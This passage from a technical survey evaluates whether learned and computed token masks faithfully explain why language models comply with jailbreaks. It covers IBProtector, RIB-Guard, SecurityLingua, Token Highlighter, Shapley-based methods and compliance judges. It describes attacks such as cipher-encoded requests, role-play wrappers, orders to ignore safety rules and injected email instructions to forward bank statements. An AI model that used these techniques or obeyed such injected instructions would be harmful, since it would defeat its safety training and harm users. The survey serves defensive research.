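A test with ciphers in an appendix favours this second explanation. The user encodes a request, for example by shifting every letter along the alphabet, and GPT-4 responds to the encoded version. Liu and colleagues applied the filter to the plain text of 50 requests before encoding it. The attacks' success rate fell from 56% to 24% for the shifted alphabet and from 30% to 18% for Morse code. The cipher presumably gets the request past the safety training, and the filter did not change the cipher, so the attacks must have failed because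 of what was missing from the encoded text.

Two defences that disturb the text at random left the shifted-alphabet attack as successful as before, so the choice of words did matter, and the extractor has clearly learned something about which ones to keep. But it can stop an attack without removing the most likely cause of the model's compliance.

### A harmless request that the filter spoiled

One of the published examples of PAIR attacks on LLaMA-2 is a prompt that isn't harmful. In it, a content creator who wants to distribute work online asks how to make it visible to a large audience. The prompt presumably began as an AdvBench request that PAIR rewrote until the harmful part was gone. LLaMA-2 answered with ordinary advice about platforms and search engines.

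The filter then removed the word "content", part of "creator" and the phrase asking for guidance through the steps. LLaMA-2 replied that the question was unclear and could be harmful, and asked the user to rephrase it.

There was no harmful compliance here, so the mask could not have isolated its cause. The filter produced a mask anyway, and the model refused because the mask had damaged the prompt. If the training set contains similar prompts, each paired with a refusal, the loss rewarded the extractor for damaging harmless requests. The scoring rule would also count the reply as a successful defence, because it contains phrases from the refusal list.

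In another published example, LLaMA-2 refused a request to help steal credit card details even before masking, and the filter still masked the prompt. The filter's output has the same form whether the target model complied harmfully, answered harmlessly or refused, so an auditor has to establish separately whether the model complied.

Liu and colleagues checked for false alarms with 100 harmless questions that contained mild swear words, and found little effect. Neither those questions nor the quiz questions resemble the content creator's prompt. A more informative check would use harmless role-play, such as the book-club prompt with a question about costumes instead of one about the murderer.

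### Explanations offered, and tests run

Liu and colleagues offer the highlighted phrases as explanations, but they also write that the extracted text is difficult for people to understand. That is unusual for an explanation, though it doesn't disqualify the phrases, because a faithful explanation can be hard to read.

The more serious gap is that none of the experiments tests faithfulness. The main ones measure attack success, the harmfulness of answers and the share of harmless questions answered. The appendices add example prompts, a different way of sampling masks, the ciphers, the similarity between original and masked prompts, other replacement tokens, other extractors, false alarms and running costs. The similarity scores come closest in name, because the paper presents them as a measure of informativeness, but they only compare the two prompts and don't involve the target model's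 output.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues replaced the extractor with three other language models, two of them much larger, and measured PAIR's success against LLaMA-2 each time. The success rate ranged from 15.0% to 24.2%, and across all their measures they found no significant difference between the extractors. They didn't compare the masks, which would be a useful test and take very little work. If the four extractors drop different tokens but still block attacks about equally well, then blocking doesn't depend on finding one particular set of words.

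In the slides for their conference talk, Liu and colleagues list faithfulness under future explorations, which seems the right place for it.

### RIB-Guard and its separate safety score

Training IBProtector requires gradients from inside the target model, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't normally provide. Liu and colleagues sketched a version that doesn't need gradients but didn't test it. *RIB-Guard* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built one using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The program draws a mask, sends the masked prompt to the target model and calculates a reward from the result. If the reward is above a running average, the extractor becomes more likely to produce that mask. Otherwise it becomes less likely to.

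The reward applies to the mask as a whole. If a mask drops 30 tokens and the target model refuses, all 30 get the same credit, even if only one was responsible. Differences between tokens emerge only over many trials, and Cai and colleagues draw a single mask per prompt in each update.

Training maximises

− λ_s · S(X_sub) + λ_u · U − λ_r · KL − α(L_M + λ_con · L_con).

The last bracket contains compactness and continuity losses like IBProtector's, and the KL term keeps the extractor close to its starting point. U is a score from a judge based on GPT-4. The judge scores the answer's helpfulness for prompts labelled harmless, and how well the model refused or redirected the request for prompts labelled harmful. The target for an attack prompt is therefore a refusal, as with IBProtector.

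The new element, S, comes from a "safety head", a classifier that Cai and colleagues trained beforehand to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifier estimates how risky the masked prompt still is, without using the target model's answer. Training rewards the extractor for dropping any word that raises this estimate, including words that had no influence on the target model.

IBProtector's training objective favours keeping the alarming words of a request, because they help the target model refuse. RIB-Guard's safety score favours dropping them, although its reward for refusals may favour keeping them. A word that RIB-Guard drops might therefore drive compliance, or it might only look dangerous. In the published harmful example, the filter drops the orders to ignore safety rules and never refuse, and keeps a short phrase that names a dangerous illegal action. This division between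 wrapper and request looks sensible, but one plausible example does not show that the dropped words drive compliance.

RIB-Guard reduced PAIR's success rate on LLaMA-2 to 12.9%, compared with 16.7% for IBProtector. When Cai and colleagues removed the safety head, the rate rose to 16.8%. Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the safety head, which does not depend on the target model's behaviour. On GPT-4 the gains were modest, with PAIR's success rate falling from 24.6% to 19.8% and GCG's from 8.3% to 6.1%.

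Cai and colleagues also varied α, which gives the clearest evidence that mask size is a setting the researcher chooses. As they raised α from 0.01 to 0.50, the share of tokens kept fell from 61% to 36%, but attack success stayed between 12.9% and 15.8%, so masks of very different sizes blocked a similar share of attacks.

The comparison on unfamiliar attacks needs correcting. Cai and colleagues report that attacks on LLaMA-2 succeeded 7.0% of the time with IBProtector and 3.8% with RIB-Guard. Liu and colleagues' own figure for IBProtector is 0.7%, which would make it the better of the two. Both papers give IBProtector the same harm score, 0.608, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely. The papers also report the same results without a filter, a 29.0% success rate and a harm score of 2.167, although Cai and colleagues describe generating 150 prompts of their own and Liu and colleagues used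 138.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness that their filter shares with IBProtector. Both sample each token's mask value independently, which can break up meanings that depend on several words, for example by dropping "not" and reversing a sentence. Cai and colleagues also warn of prompts whose harmful meaning appears only after masking.

### SecurityLingua and the user's intention

Li and colleagues trained SecurityLingua without any target model. Their extractor learns from labels that mark each word to be preserved or discarded. The loss is the average cross-entropy, which is low when the extractor gives high probability to the correct labels, so the meaning of a low loss depends entirely on where the labels come from.

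Li and colleagues used other language models to build their training examples. For long prompts, they instructed a model to keep only the user's intention. For short prompts, they had a model add context, and the original prompt served as the intention. A matching program then found the words of the intention in the longer text and labelled them "preserve". The dataset has about 221,000 examples, far more than IBProtector's, and includes harmless prompts from a collection built around jailbreaks.

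GPT-4o refused to label over 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so Li and colleagues passed those on to Mistral-Large and, for the last 0.7%, to a version of Llama with its safety training removed. The models also reworded the text or invented content, so Li and colleagues discarded the examples with the worst mismatches.

SecurityLingua's mask therefore predicts what another language model would call the user's intention. For the book-club prompt, the ideal output would be "Who is the murderer in the novel?" That reasonably identifies what in the text is harmful, but it doesn't explain why an assistant complied.

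The filter also leaves the user's prompt intact. It adds the extracted intention to the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the target model. The attacks' average success rate fell from 35% to 1% across four kinds of attack and three models, and GPT-4 refused none of the questions in four ordinary benchmarks. Every driver in the wrapper was still there when the model refused, so the warning outweighed the drivers without anyone having to find them. That helps with defence, but it doesn't help explain why the model complied without the warning.

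Li and colleagues write that labelling individual words guarantees the "faithfulness" of the extraction, by which they seem to mean that the output contains only words from the user's prompt. That guarantee is useful, but it is unrelated to faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### Learned masks for agents

Other recent work uses learned masks against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *CommandSans* (2025) trains a tagger to recognise instructions addressed to an AI system and deletes them from the output of the agent's tools. A language model produced the training labels by tagging such instructions. In one training example, the tagger should keep a list of requests to the human reader and delete only the sentence that asks an email assistant to forward bank statements. *Attention is All You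 Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also predicts a label for every token and deletes those it classifies as injected.

These masks are easier to check than a jailbreak mask, because an injected instruction is added text, and a researcher who planted it knows where it begins and ends. But the labels record only where the instruction is, so they don't show whether the agent would have obeyed it or which of its words mattered.

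*PARSE* (2026) describes attacks that are disguised as ordinary professional documents and contain none of the usual signs of an instruction. As far as its authors know, no one has tested whether token tagging works against them. A sentence that reads like a routine legal clause could mislead an agent, and a tagger trained to find commands might leave every word of it unmarked.

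## Masks computed from gradients, deletions and Shapley values

Token scores calculated by running the target model on a prompt, or on altered versions of it, are better evidence of why the model complies than a mask predicted from the text alone. The strength of that evidence depends on the calculation, because gradients, deletions and Shapley values (averages over thousands of deletions) measure different things. An auditor can work out what each one measures before running any test.

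### Token Highlighter and its stock sentence

Token Highlighter, the filter by Hu, Chen and Ho that weakens the tokens it marks, calculates its scores from gradients. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) and *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) both set out the method. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and y a fixed sentence such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The filter takes four steps:

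1. It calculates the affirmation loss, −log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ), which is low when the target model is likely to begin its reply with y.
2. It gives each token i the score ‖gᵢ‖₂, where gᵢ is the gradient of log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) with respect to xᵢ. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding, and ‖gᵢ‖₂ is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.
3. It marks the tokens with the highest scores, up to a set share of the prompt.
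4. It multiplies the embedding of each marked token by β, a number between 0 and 1, and the target model answers the altered prompt.

A lower β means a stronger defence, and β = 1 changes nothing.

The norm measures local sensitivity, the fastest rate at which log P(y) can change as the embedding moves slightly in any direction. It has no sign, so a token that makes the sentence less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. The last step, however, moves the embedding only towards zero. For small changes, the effect on log P(y) is roughly −(1 − β) gᵢ · xᵢ, where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

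Three invented tokens, with embeddings of only two numbers, show the difference. Each has the gradient (3, 4), and β is 0.5.

| Embedding | Score (norm of the gradient) | gᵢ · xᵢ | Estimated change in log P(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (0.4, −0.3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.2, −0.1) | 5 | −1 | +0.5 |

The filter would rank these tokens equally, although halving the embedding makes the sentence less likely for one token and more likely for another. The same run produces both the norm and gᵢ · xᵢ, so an auditor should ask for both.

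Halving an embedding differs from both a tiny change and half a deletion. Models such as Llama and Mistral rescale each token's vector to a standard size before each layer's calculations, which almost cancels the halving in the first layer. The effect comes mostly from later layers, where the token's own content makes up a smaller part of the information at its position.

The larger problem is that the sentence y, a stock offer to help, is only a stand-in for harmful compliance. The library assistant gives away the ending by writing the librarian's next line, which wouldn't begin with an offer to help. The instruction to reply with that line therefore probably makes y less likely and the spoiler more likely. If Token Highlighter marked the instruction, it would be right that those words matter, but it would have marked them for their effect on y rather than on the spoiler.

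Some of Hu and colleagues' published examples are nevertheless encouraging. On prompts with a garbled string, the highlighted tokens all lie inside the string. On readable prompts, the highlights cover role-play, storytelling and an instruction to begin the reply with an affirmation. That instruction would score highly even if it contributed nothing to compliance, because it asks for something very close to the stock sentence y. The role-play and storytelling are better candidates for what causes compliance, since neither mentions that sentence.

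A high score supports only the claim that small changes to this token's embedding can move the probability of this sentence more than equally small changes to most other tokens can. *Tracing Target Answers* adapts the same score to a task that involves no refusal, finding an answer that an attacker has planted in documents a model retrieves.

### Shrinking the marked tokens at several strengths

Hu and colleagues originally tested the filter on LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, with six attack methods on Vicuna. Marking more tokens or shrinking them further lowered attack success but also worsened answers to ordinary questions.

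*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, is more informative about why the filter works. It examines attention weights, which set how much information a model takes from each earlier token. The researchers measured the attention on the request when the model is about to write its first word, and divided it by the attention the request gets without a wrapper. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 while GCG optimised a string whose length stayed at 60 tokens, so the fall wasn't just an effect of adding text.

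They then ran Token Highlighter against GCG prompts on four models, with β set to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Stronger shrinking (lower β) reduced attack success and moved attention back towards the request. This steady response is reasonable evidence that the marked tokens matter to the attack.

This result is weaker evidence that the gradient scores found the right tokens, because SmoothLLM, which alters characters at random, produced the same pattern. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues left the request intact and replaced a random share of the wrapper with the letter "x". Attack success fell as the share grew, for both readable and garbled attacks. Damage almost anywhere in the wrapper seems to weaken the attack, so testing the scores would require a comparison that shrinks the same number of randomly chosen wrapper tokens, which is missing.

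The study also compared the defences on prompts from four attack methods, using only prompts that had succeeded without a defence. Answer quality here is the percentage of ordinary prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success, Token Highlighter | Attack success, SmoothLLM | Quality, no defence | Quality, Token Highlighter | Quality, SmoothLLM |
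|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 64% | 79.5 | 79.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 26% | 79.1 | 80.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 28% | 9% | 86.8 | 84.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 25% | 17% | 87.1 | 87.4 | 71.7 |

Token Highlighter barely affects ordinary answers, which is an advantage over SmoothLLM. The attack figures don't show its full strength, because Hu and colleagues tuned both filters to match their own new defence, which sharpens the model's attention without marking any tokens. That defence let through 51% of attacks on average, compared with 48% for Token Highlighter.

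On Mistral, three-quarters of the attacks still worked after the shrinking. Either the marked tokens weren't necessary for compliance, or β was too high to show that they were. Deleting those tokens would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Deleting one token at a time

Leave-one-out deletion does without a stock sentence. Let N be the set of all tokens in the prompt and v(S) a measure of the output when the model receives only the tokens in S, such as the share of sampled replies that give substantive help. The score of token i is

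v(N) − v(N without i).

A positive score means that deleting the token reduced compliance. The method takes one measurement for the full prompt and one for each token, and doesn't require access to the model's internals. If deletion means setting the embedding to zero, gᵢ · xᵢ approximates this score. Yin and Neubig's erasure score applies leave-one-out to the difference between a fact and a foil, so an auditor can use it with refusal as the foil.

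The score measures how much compliance changes when a token is removed in a particular way and the rest of the prompt stays in place, so it can only support a claim that the token is necessary within that prompt. Redundant causes, such as two wrapper sentences that are each enough on their own, therefore score zero. Single tokens are especially likely to be redundant because prompts contain repetition. For example, deleting "librarian's" from the book-club instruction leaves "a librarian" in the sentence about the play. Deleting whole sentences reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

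TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, also ranks words by leave-one-out, then replaces the highest-ranked words with synonyms until the label changes. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) used one classifier's rankings to attack a more robust system built on top of it. The attack succeeded on 92% of short film-review sentences and changed 2.5 words on average. This suggests that the rankings were useful even against a system they weren't calculated on, although Wang and Jia skipped the usual check that the sentence keeps its meaning and didn't compare the rankings with a random word order.

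### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with redundancy by measuring a token's effect in many different contexts. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are tokens, and the share of token i among n tokens is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other tokens and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding token i to S. The first is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i in a random order. The value is therefore the average effect of adding the token when the tokens arrive in random order.

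Shapley values are attractive because they add up to v(N) minus the value for an empty prompt, so they divide up the whole effect, and because two tokens that contribute equally to every subset get equal shares.

Shapley values depend on the choice of players as well as the formula. If every token is a player, part of the credit for compliance goes to the request. To isolate the wrapper's effect, an auditor should keep the request in every version and treat only the parts of the wrapper as players. The values then add up to that effect, which is compliance with the full prompt minus compliance with the plain request.

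A Shapley value averages a part's effect over partial prompts, most of which no user would send. It doesn't establish that the part is necessary or sufficient. Two wrapper sentences get equal shares whether either one alone is enough or both are required, because their roles are symmetrical in both cases. The results for individual subsets show the difference, so an auditor should keep them.

Shapley values take a lot of computation mainly because the number of subsets doubles with each added player. A wrapper split into 30 tokens has more than a billion subsets, while one split into five sentences has 32. Researchers who want token-level values usually sample random orders and accept some error.

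### EnsembleSHAP and the vote of a defended model

Some defences already run the target model on many random subsets of a prompt. RA-LLM, which Wang and Jia studied, deletes a random 40% of the words, sends the rest to Vicuna-7B and labels that version harmful or not by checking the reply for keywords. It repeats this 500 times and rejects the prompt if more than 10% of the versions are labelled harmful. This makes RA-LLM an ensemble, a system that combines many outputs into one verdict.

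Calculating ordinary Shapley values for such a system is expensive. If the calculation used 1,000 altered prompts and the defence ran each one 500 times, it would need half a million runs. EnsembleSHAP reuses the labels that the defence has already produced, which takes about 0.03 seconds. The score of word i is

αᵢ = (1/d) · Pr(h(z) = ŷ | z contains i),

where d is the number of words, z a random subset, h(z) its label and ŷ the verdict on the whole prompt. In other words, it looks only at the subsets that contain the word and asks what share of them match the verdict. Wang and Jia prove that the scores add up to the share of all subsets that match the verdict, and that they rank words in the same order as Shapley values for that share.

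This method supports causal claims better than a gradient does, because the defence chooses the words at random and so runs a small randomised experiment on damaged prompts. Suppose that 70% of all subsets match the verdict, but 76% of those containing a certain word do. If 40% of the words are deleted, including that word raises the match rate by an average of (0.76 − 0.70) / 0.4, or 15 percentage points. Since the subsets are all the same size, this is the effect of including the word in place of another one.

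Wang and Jia tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring words and rerunning the whole defence. They used 100 prompts for each attack, all of which had succeeded against undefended Vicuna. LIME, one of the methods they compared, fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs on altered inputs. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the verdict changed.

| Attack | Words deleted | EnsembleSHAP | LIME | Shapley values |
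|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 10% | 15% | 15% | 11% |
| GCG | 20% | 24% | 23% | 19% |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 38% | 34% | 15% |
| AutoDAN | 20% | 46% | 32% | 18% |
| DAN | 10% | 85% | 54% | 33% |
| DAN | 20% | 74% | 38% | 33% |

EnsembleSHAP clearly leads on DAN, but on GCG it differs from LIME by at most one prompt. To save computation, Wang and Jia calculated the LIME and Shapley scores on undefended Vicuna but tested them on the ensemble, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between the two systems. The table doesn't show that LIME or Shapley values explain undefended Vicuna any worse.

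More importantly, EnsembleSHAP explains the ensemble's decisions, not those of undefended Vicuna. Vicuna answered all of these prompts, while the ensemble let through only 1% of the GCG prompts, 10% of AutoDAN and 32% of DAN. For most prompts, the scores therefore explain why the ensemble rejected something that Vicuna had answered. Wang and Jia count a high-scoring word as correct if it belongs to the harmful request rather than the wrapper. By that standard, 66% of the ten highest-scoring words were correct for GCG, 43% for AutoDAN and 38% for DAN.

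If the ensemble rejected about 68 of the 100 DAN prompts, then at least 17 of the 85 changed verdicts went from accepted to rejected. The words deleted from those prompts had helped them get past the defence, so they are much closer to drivers of compliance. The averages don't show this, so reporting changes to rejection separately from changes to acceptance would make the test far more useful.

The rejection rule also affects the figures. A prompt stays rejected if just over 10% of its versions are labelled harmful, so deleting important words may reduce the number of harmful labels without changing the verdict. This could partly explain the low rates for GCG. The drop from 85% to 74% on DAN is another reason for caution, since deleting more words apparently reversed some of the changes in verdict.

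Two more tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo and treated each ten-word stretch as a unit. Deleting the top 20% of these units changed the verdict on 88% of prompts from an attack called AIR and 94% from one called JAM. These rates are high, but the tests included no other methods or random deletions for comparison.

EnsembleSHAP also has a guarantee that the other methods lack. Wang and Jia prove that if an attacker changes the verdict by altering words, at least a minimum number of those words must appear among the top scores, even if the attacker tries to keep them out of the explanation. The proof relies on the fact that altered words can only affect subsets that contain at least one of them, so changing the vote tends to raise their scores. Wang and Jia calculated the minimum for text and image classifiers, not for jailbreak prompts. The guarantee gets weaker as the attacker changes more words,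 and a jailbreak wrapper can make up most of a prompt.

### ConceptX and the effect of removing one word

In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) object that token scores often highlight uninformative words such as "the". Their method, ConceptX, scores only content words that have entries in ConceptNet, a large database of word meanings.

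ConceptX keeps some of the concepts in a prompt and either removes the others or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms. It then compares the new reply with a target text:

v(S) = cos(E(f(S)), E(t)),

where S is the set of concepts kept, f(S) the model's reply, t the target and E a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine (cos) is higher when the meanings are more similar. The target can be the model's original reply, a reference text or a single word such as "harmful". A concept's score is the average of v over the sampled sets that include it minus the average over those that don't. This resembles a Shapley value but weights the subsets differently, so the scores don't necessarily add up to the whole effect.

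A high score is evidence that including the word moves the reply's meaning towards the target, which is different from moving the model from refusal to compliance. For example, replacing "murderer" with "author" in the book-club prompt changes the reply completely, but the assistant may be equally willing to answer either version.

In their jailbreak experiment, Amara and colleagues removed the single highest-scoring word from each of 1,113 short attack prompts, sent the shortened prompts to Mistral-7B and had another model judge the replies. They also removed words at random, a control that the Token Highlighter tests lack.

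| How they chose the word to remove | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No removal | 46.3% |
| At random | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP, which scores all tokens | 31.2% |
| ConceptX with neutral replacements | 28.1% |
| ConceptX with removals | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o mini picked the word | 23.3% |

The best version of ConceptX lowered attack success by 22 points, while removing a random word lowered it by 8. The 14-point difference is good evidence that ConceptX's choices matter. It may overstate the quality of the scores, though, because the random choice could fall on a word like "the" or "of", which ConceptX never picks. Removing a random content word would be a fairer control.

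The experiment allows words to be removed from the request itself. Amara and colleagues note that nouns such as "drug" usually carry the harmful meaning, and a prompt without its harmful noun may no longer ask for anything harmful. Consistent with this concern, GPT-4o mini picked words slightly more effectively when asked which token was responsible for the harmful answer, without any calculation on altered prompts. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment on prompts that Mistral had actually answered, removing words only from the wrapper.

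In a test of gender bias, Amara and colleagues added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to 240 neutral instructions. ConceptX ranked the gender word among the top two more than half the time, compared with less than 10% for TokenSHAP. The replies weren't always biased, so the gender word wasn't always a cause, and the test doesn't have a known answer for every instruction. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that ConceptX can miss "not" because it leaves out function words. It would probably also miss most of a garbled attack string, which is unlikely to have an entry in ConceptNet.

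### Attention biases and a test with a planted answer

In all these tests, nobody knows which tokens a method should have found. Zhang, Wang and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025). In a long, irrelevant text, they hid a sentence giving the password to an invented place, then asked the model for the password. If the model answered correctly, they calculated the share of the total score that fell on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

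The same work introduces Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). Before the model converts its attention scores into weights, ABO adds a number bⱼ to the score of token j in every layer and every attention head. A bias of 0.69 doubles that token's weight relative to tokens with no bias. ABO searches for the biases that minimise

L(b) = −log P_b(y | x) + λ Σ σ(bᵢ),

where P_b(y | x) is the probability of the target output with the biases in place, σ squeezes each bias into a number between 0 and 1, and λ controls how strongly the method discourages large biases. The learned biases are the scores.

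| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| AT2 (based on a linear model) | 21.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 15.4% |

ABO is clearly the best of these methods, but even in the shortest texts it gives more than half of its total score to irrelevant tokens. The gradient norm, which Token Highlighter also uses, does little better than giving every token the same score. Its target here was the correct password rather than a stock sentence, so a badly chosen target doesn't explain the poor result.

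A ranking can still be useful when the scores are spread over many tokens. Zhang and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and tested Qwen3-14B on questions about the remaining text. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% for the gradient norm and 81.7% for ABO. With 90% removed, it was 41.0% for the gradient norm and 65.1% for ABO. Gradient norms seem adequate for discarding irrelevant text but poor at picking out the few tokens that matter most, which is the harder task and the one Token Highlighter uses them for.

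The planted password is a strong test because the model can't get the answer from anywhere else. The assumption that the surrounding text has no influence is less certain, because irrelevant text can distract a model and lower the probability of the right answer. Looking up a password also differs from complying with a wrapped request, where several parts of the prompt may work together.

Zhang and colleagues describe ABO's scores as causal by construction. This construction supports the claim that giving a token more attention, in combination with the other biases, would make the target output more likely. They demonstrate the effect with a text that contains three messages with contradictory passwords. The model preferred the first, but a growing bias towards the second message raised the probability of its password from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer. The second message could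 change the output even though the original answer didn't come from it. On a jailbreak prompt, ABO could likewise mark words that would push the model towards compliance if it attended to them more. An auditor would have to remove those words to see whether compliance depended on them.

The penalty can also be reduced without changing the output, because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, and lowering every bias by the same amount preserves those differences. Unless the program limits the biases in some other way, their final values depend partly on where the search starts and when it stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs, so an auditor should repeat the calculation and compare the rankings.

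Their main experiments don't cover jailbreaks. The experiment closest to a jailbreak test replaced the marked tokens with spaces in 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, which reduced Mistral-7B's average toxicity score from 0.53 to 0.24. With AT2, the score fell to 0.28. The experiment didn't include random removal for comparison.

| Method | Quantity explained | Access needed | Evidence of faithfulness for jailbreaks |
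|---|---|---|---|
| Token Highlighter | Sensitivity of a stock sentence to small changes in each embedding | Model weights and gradients | Stronger shrinking blocks more attacks; no comparison with random tokens |
| Leave-one-out | Effect of deleting one token from the full prompt | Model outputs | Measures its own deletions directly; misses redundant causes |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding a token to partial prompts | Model outputs, for many versions | Changed 11–33% of verdicts, but on an ensemble they weren't calculated for |
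| EnsembleSHAP | Share of random subsets containing a word that match the ensemble's verdict | The defence's existing outputs | Changed 15–85% of the ensemble's verdicts; no evidence about the undefended model |
| ConceptX | Effect of a content word on the meaning of the reply | Model outputs and a text-comparison program | Removing one word beat random removal by 14 points; the request wasn't held fixed |
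| ABO | Attention changes that make a target output more likely | Model weights and attention scores | Best result on planted passwords; no jailbreak test in the main experiments |

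## Measuring compliance and computing the two standard scores

Deletion scores and Shapley values both depend on v(S), the compliance measured when the model receives only the tokens in S. To measure it, a person or program must judge whether each reply gives substantive help with the request. A bad rule for judging can make a useless mask look accurate, so an auditor should settle the rule before examining any mask.

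### Refusal keywords

One way to measure compliance is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". This costs nothing to run and always gives the same reply the same label. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and isn't an error message from the provider.

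Phrase matching is fairly good at recognising refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares automatic labels with those of three people on replies to 450 test prompts. Where the people agreed with each other, phrase matching gave the same label as they did 90.0% of the time, and a trained classifier called WildGuard 96.3% of the time. But a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. Keyword matching counts this as a successful attack.

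Small details of the rule can matter too. The search pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) originally missed several refusals because the model's replies spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. The same study counts any reply under 50 characters as a refusal. That may suit the longer answers it examines, but the library assistant could give away the ending in far fewer characters, and the rule would wrongly count that reply as a refusal.

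*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how well keywords separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones in 12 combinations of model and attack. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest and highest scores came from the same multi-turn attack on two different models, but the 0.95 is based on only three successful jailbreaks.

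### The first word of the reply

An auditor can measure compliance without generating replies by reading the probability of the first token, or of a fixed sentence like the one Token Highlighter uses. This takes one run of the model and gives an exact number. Kumar and Ahuja use the first token when they search for causes inside the model, because generating a full reply after every change would take too long.

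They also checked how often the first word of a reply fails to distinguish compliance from refusal. They paired plain requests that the model refused with successful jailbreaks for the same requests, and counted the pairs in which both replies began with the same word. This happened in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) for Gemma-2-2B.

These percentages cover only the original prompts, so they are not error rates for a test of masks. Masking creates new prompts, and the replies to them may open like a refusal and then comply. The percentages also leave out replies that open with a different word from the original refusal but still refuse.

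The first words that refusals and compliant replies share come mostly from a few types of jailbreak, so an auditor can often predict them. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, the model refuses in its first sentence and then gives a second answer that complies. In another, the prompt asks for several numbered pieces of writing, so the reply begins with the Roman numeral "I", which matches the first word of "I cannot". The harmful text comes in the second piece.

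The opposite error occurs when a reply starts by complying and then declines, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes. A detector that reads only the opening will miss the refusal. Park and colleagues tracked the balance between words typical of compliance and of refusal as models wrote. Over the first five tokens, this balance separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones with a score of 0.77 on the same scale as before. But averaged over the whole reply, it leaned towards compliance in half of the failed jailbreaks.

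Kumar and Ahuja compared their method with two others on full answers, using 50 Llama prompts, and theirs still performed best. The first token may therefore be good enough for ranking methods, but it is a poor measure of how often a model complies.

### Judges that read the whole answer

The definition of harmful compliance requires substantive help, so something has to read the whole answer. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, called a judge. Park and colleagues ran three judges on the same 720 replies:

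| Judge | Share of replies counted as successful attacks | Agreement with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 39.6% | – |
| HarmBench | 33.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 87.8% |

Llama Guard and GPT-4o differ by 3.3 points overall, but they disagree on about 88 individual replies. GPT-4o alone labelled about 56 of these as successes and Llama Guard alone labelled about 32, so most of the disagreement cancels in the totals. It may not cancel in a test of a mask, because the test compares each prompt with an altered version of itself.

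Two of the researchers also labelled 240 replies, chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed. They classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. Of the other 132, GPT-4o agreed with them on 103, Llama Guard on 102 and HarmBench on 88. Agreement would be higher on an ordinary sample, but partial answers are a large part of what makes compliance difficult to measure.

An automatic evaluator can count about as many successful attacks as a human does, even when the two mostly flag different replies. Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic evaluators to 1,040 replies, of which a human annotator had counted 48 (4.6%) as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 (5.6%), but only 13 of those were among the annotator's 48. Many of the others were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, which the tool flagged because it scores the reply without the request.

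The choice of cutoff can change the measured success rate as much as the choice of judge. One of Wan and colleagues' judges scored harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did. The study's human labels come from a single annotator, so they serve more as a reference point than as correct answers.

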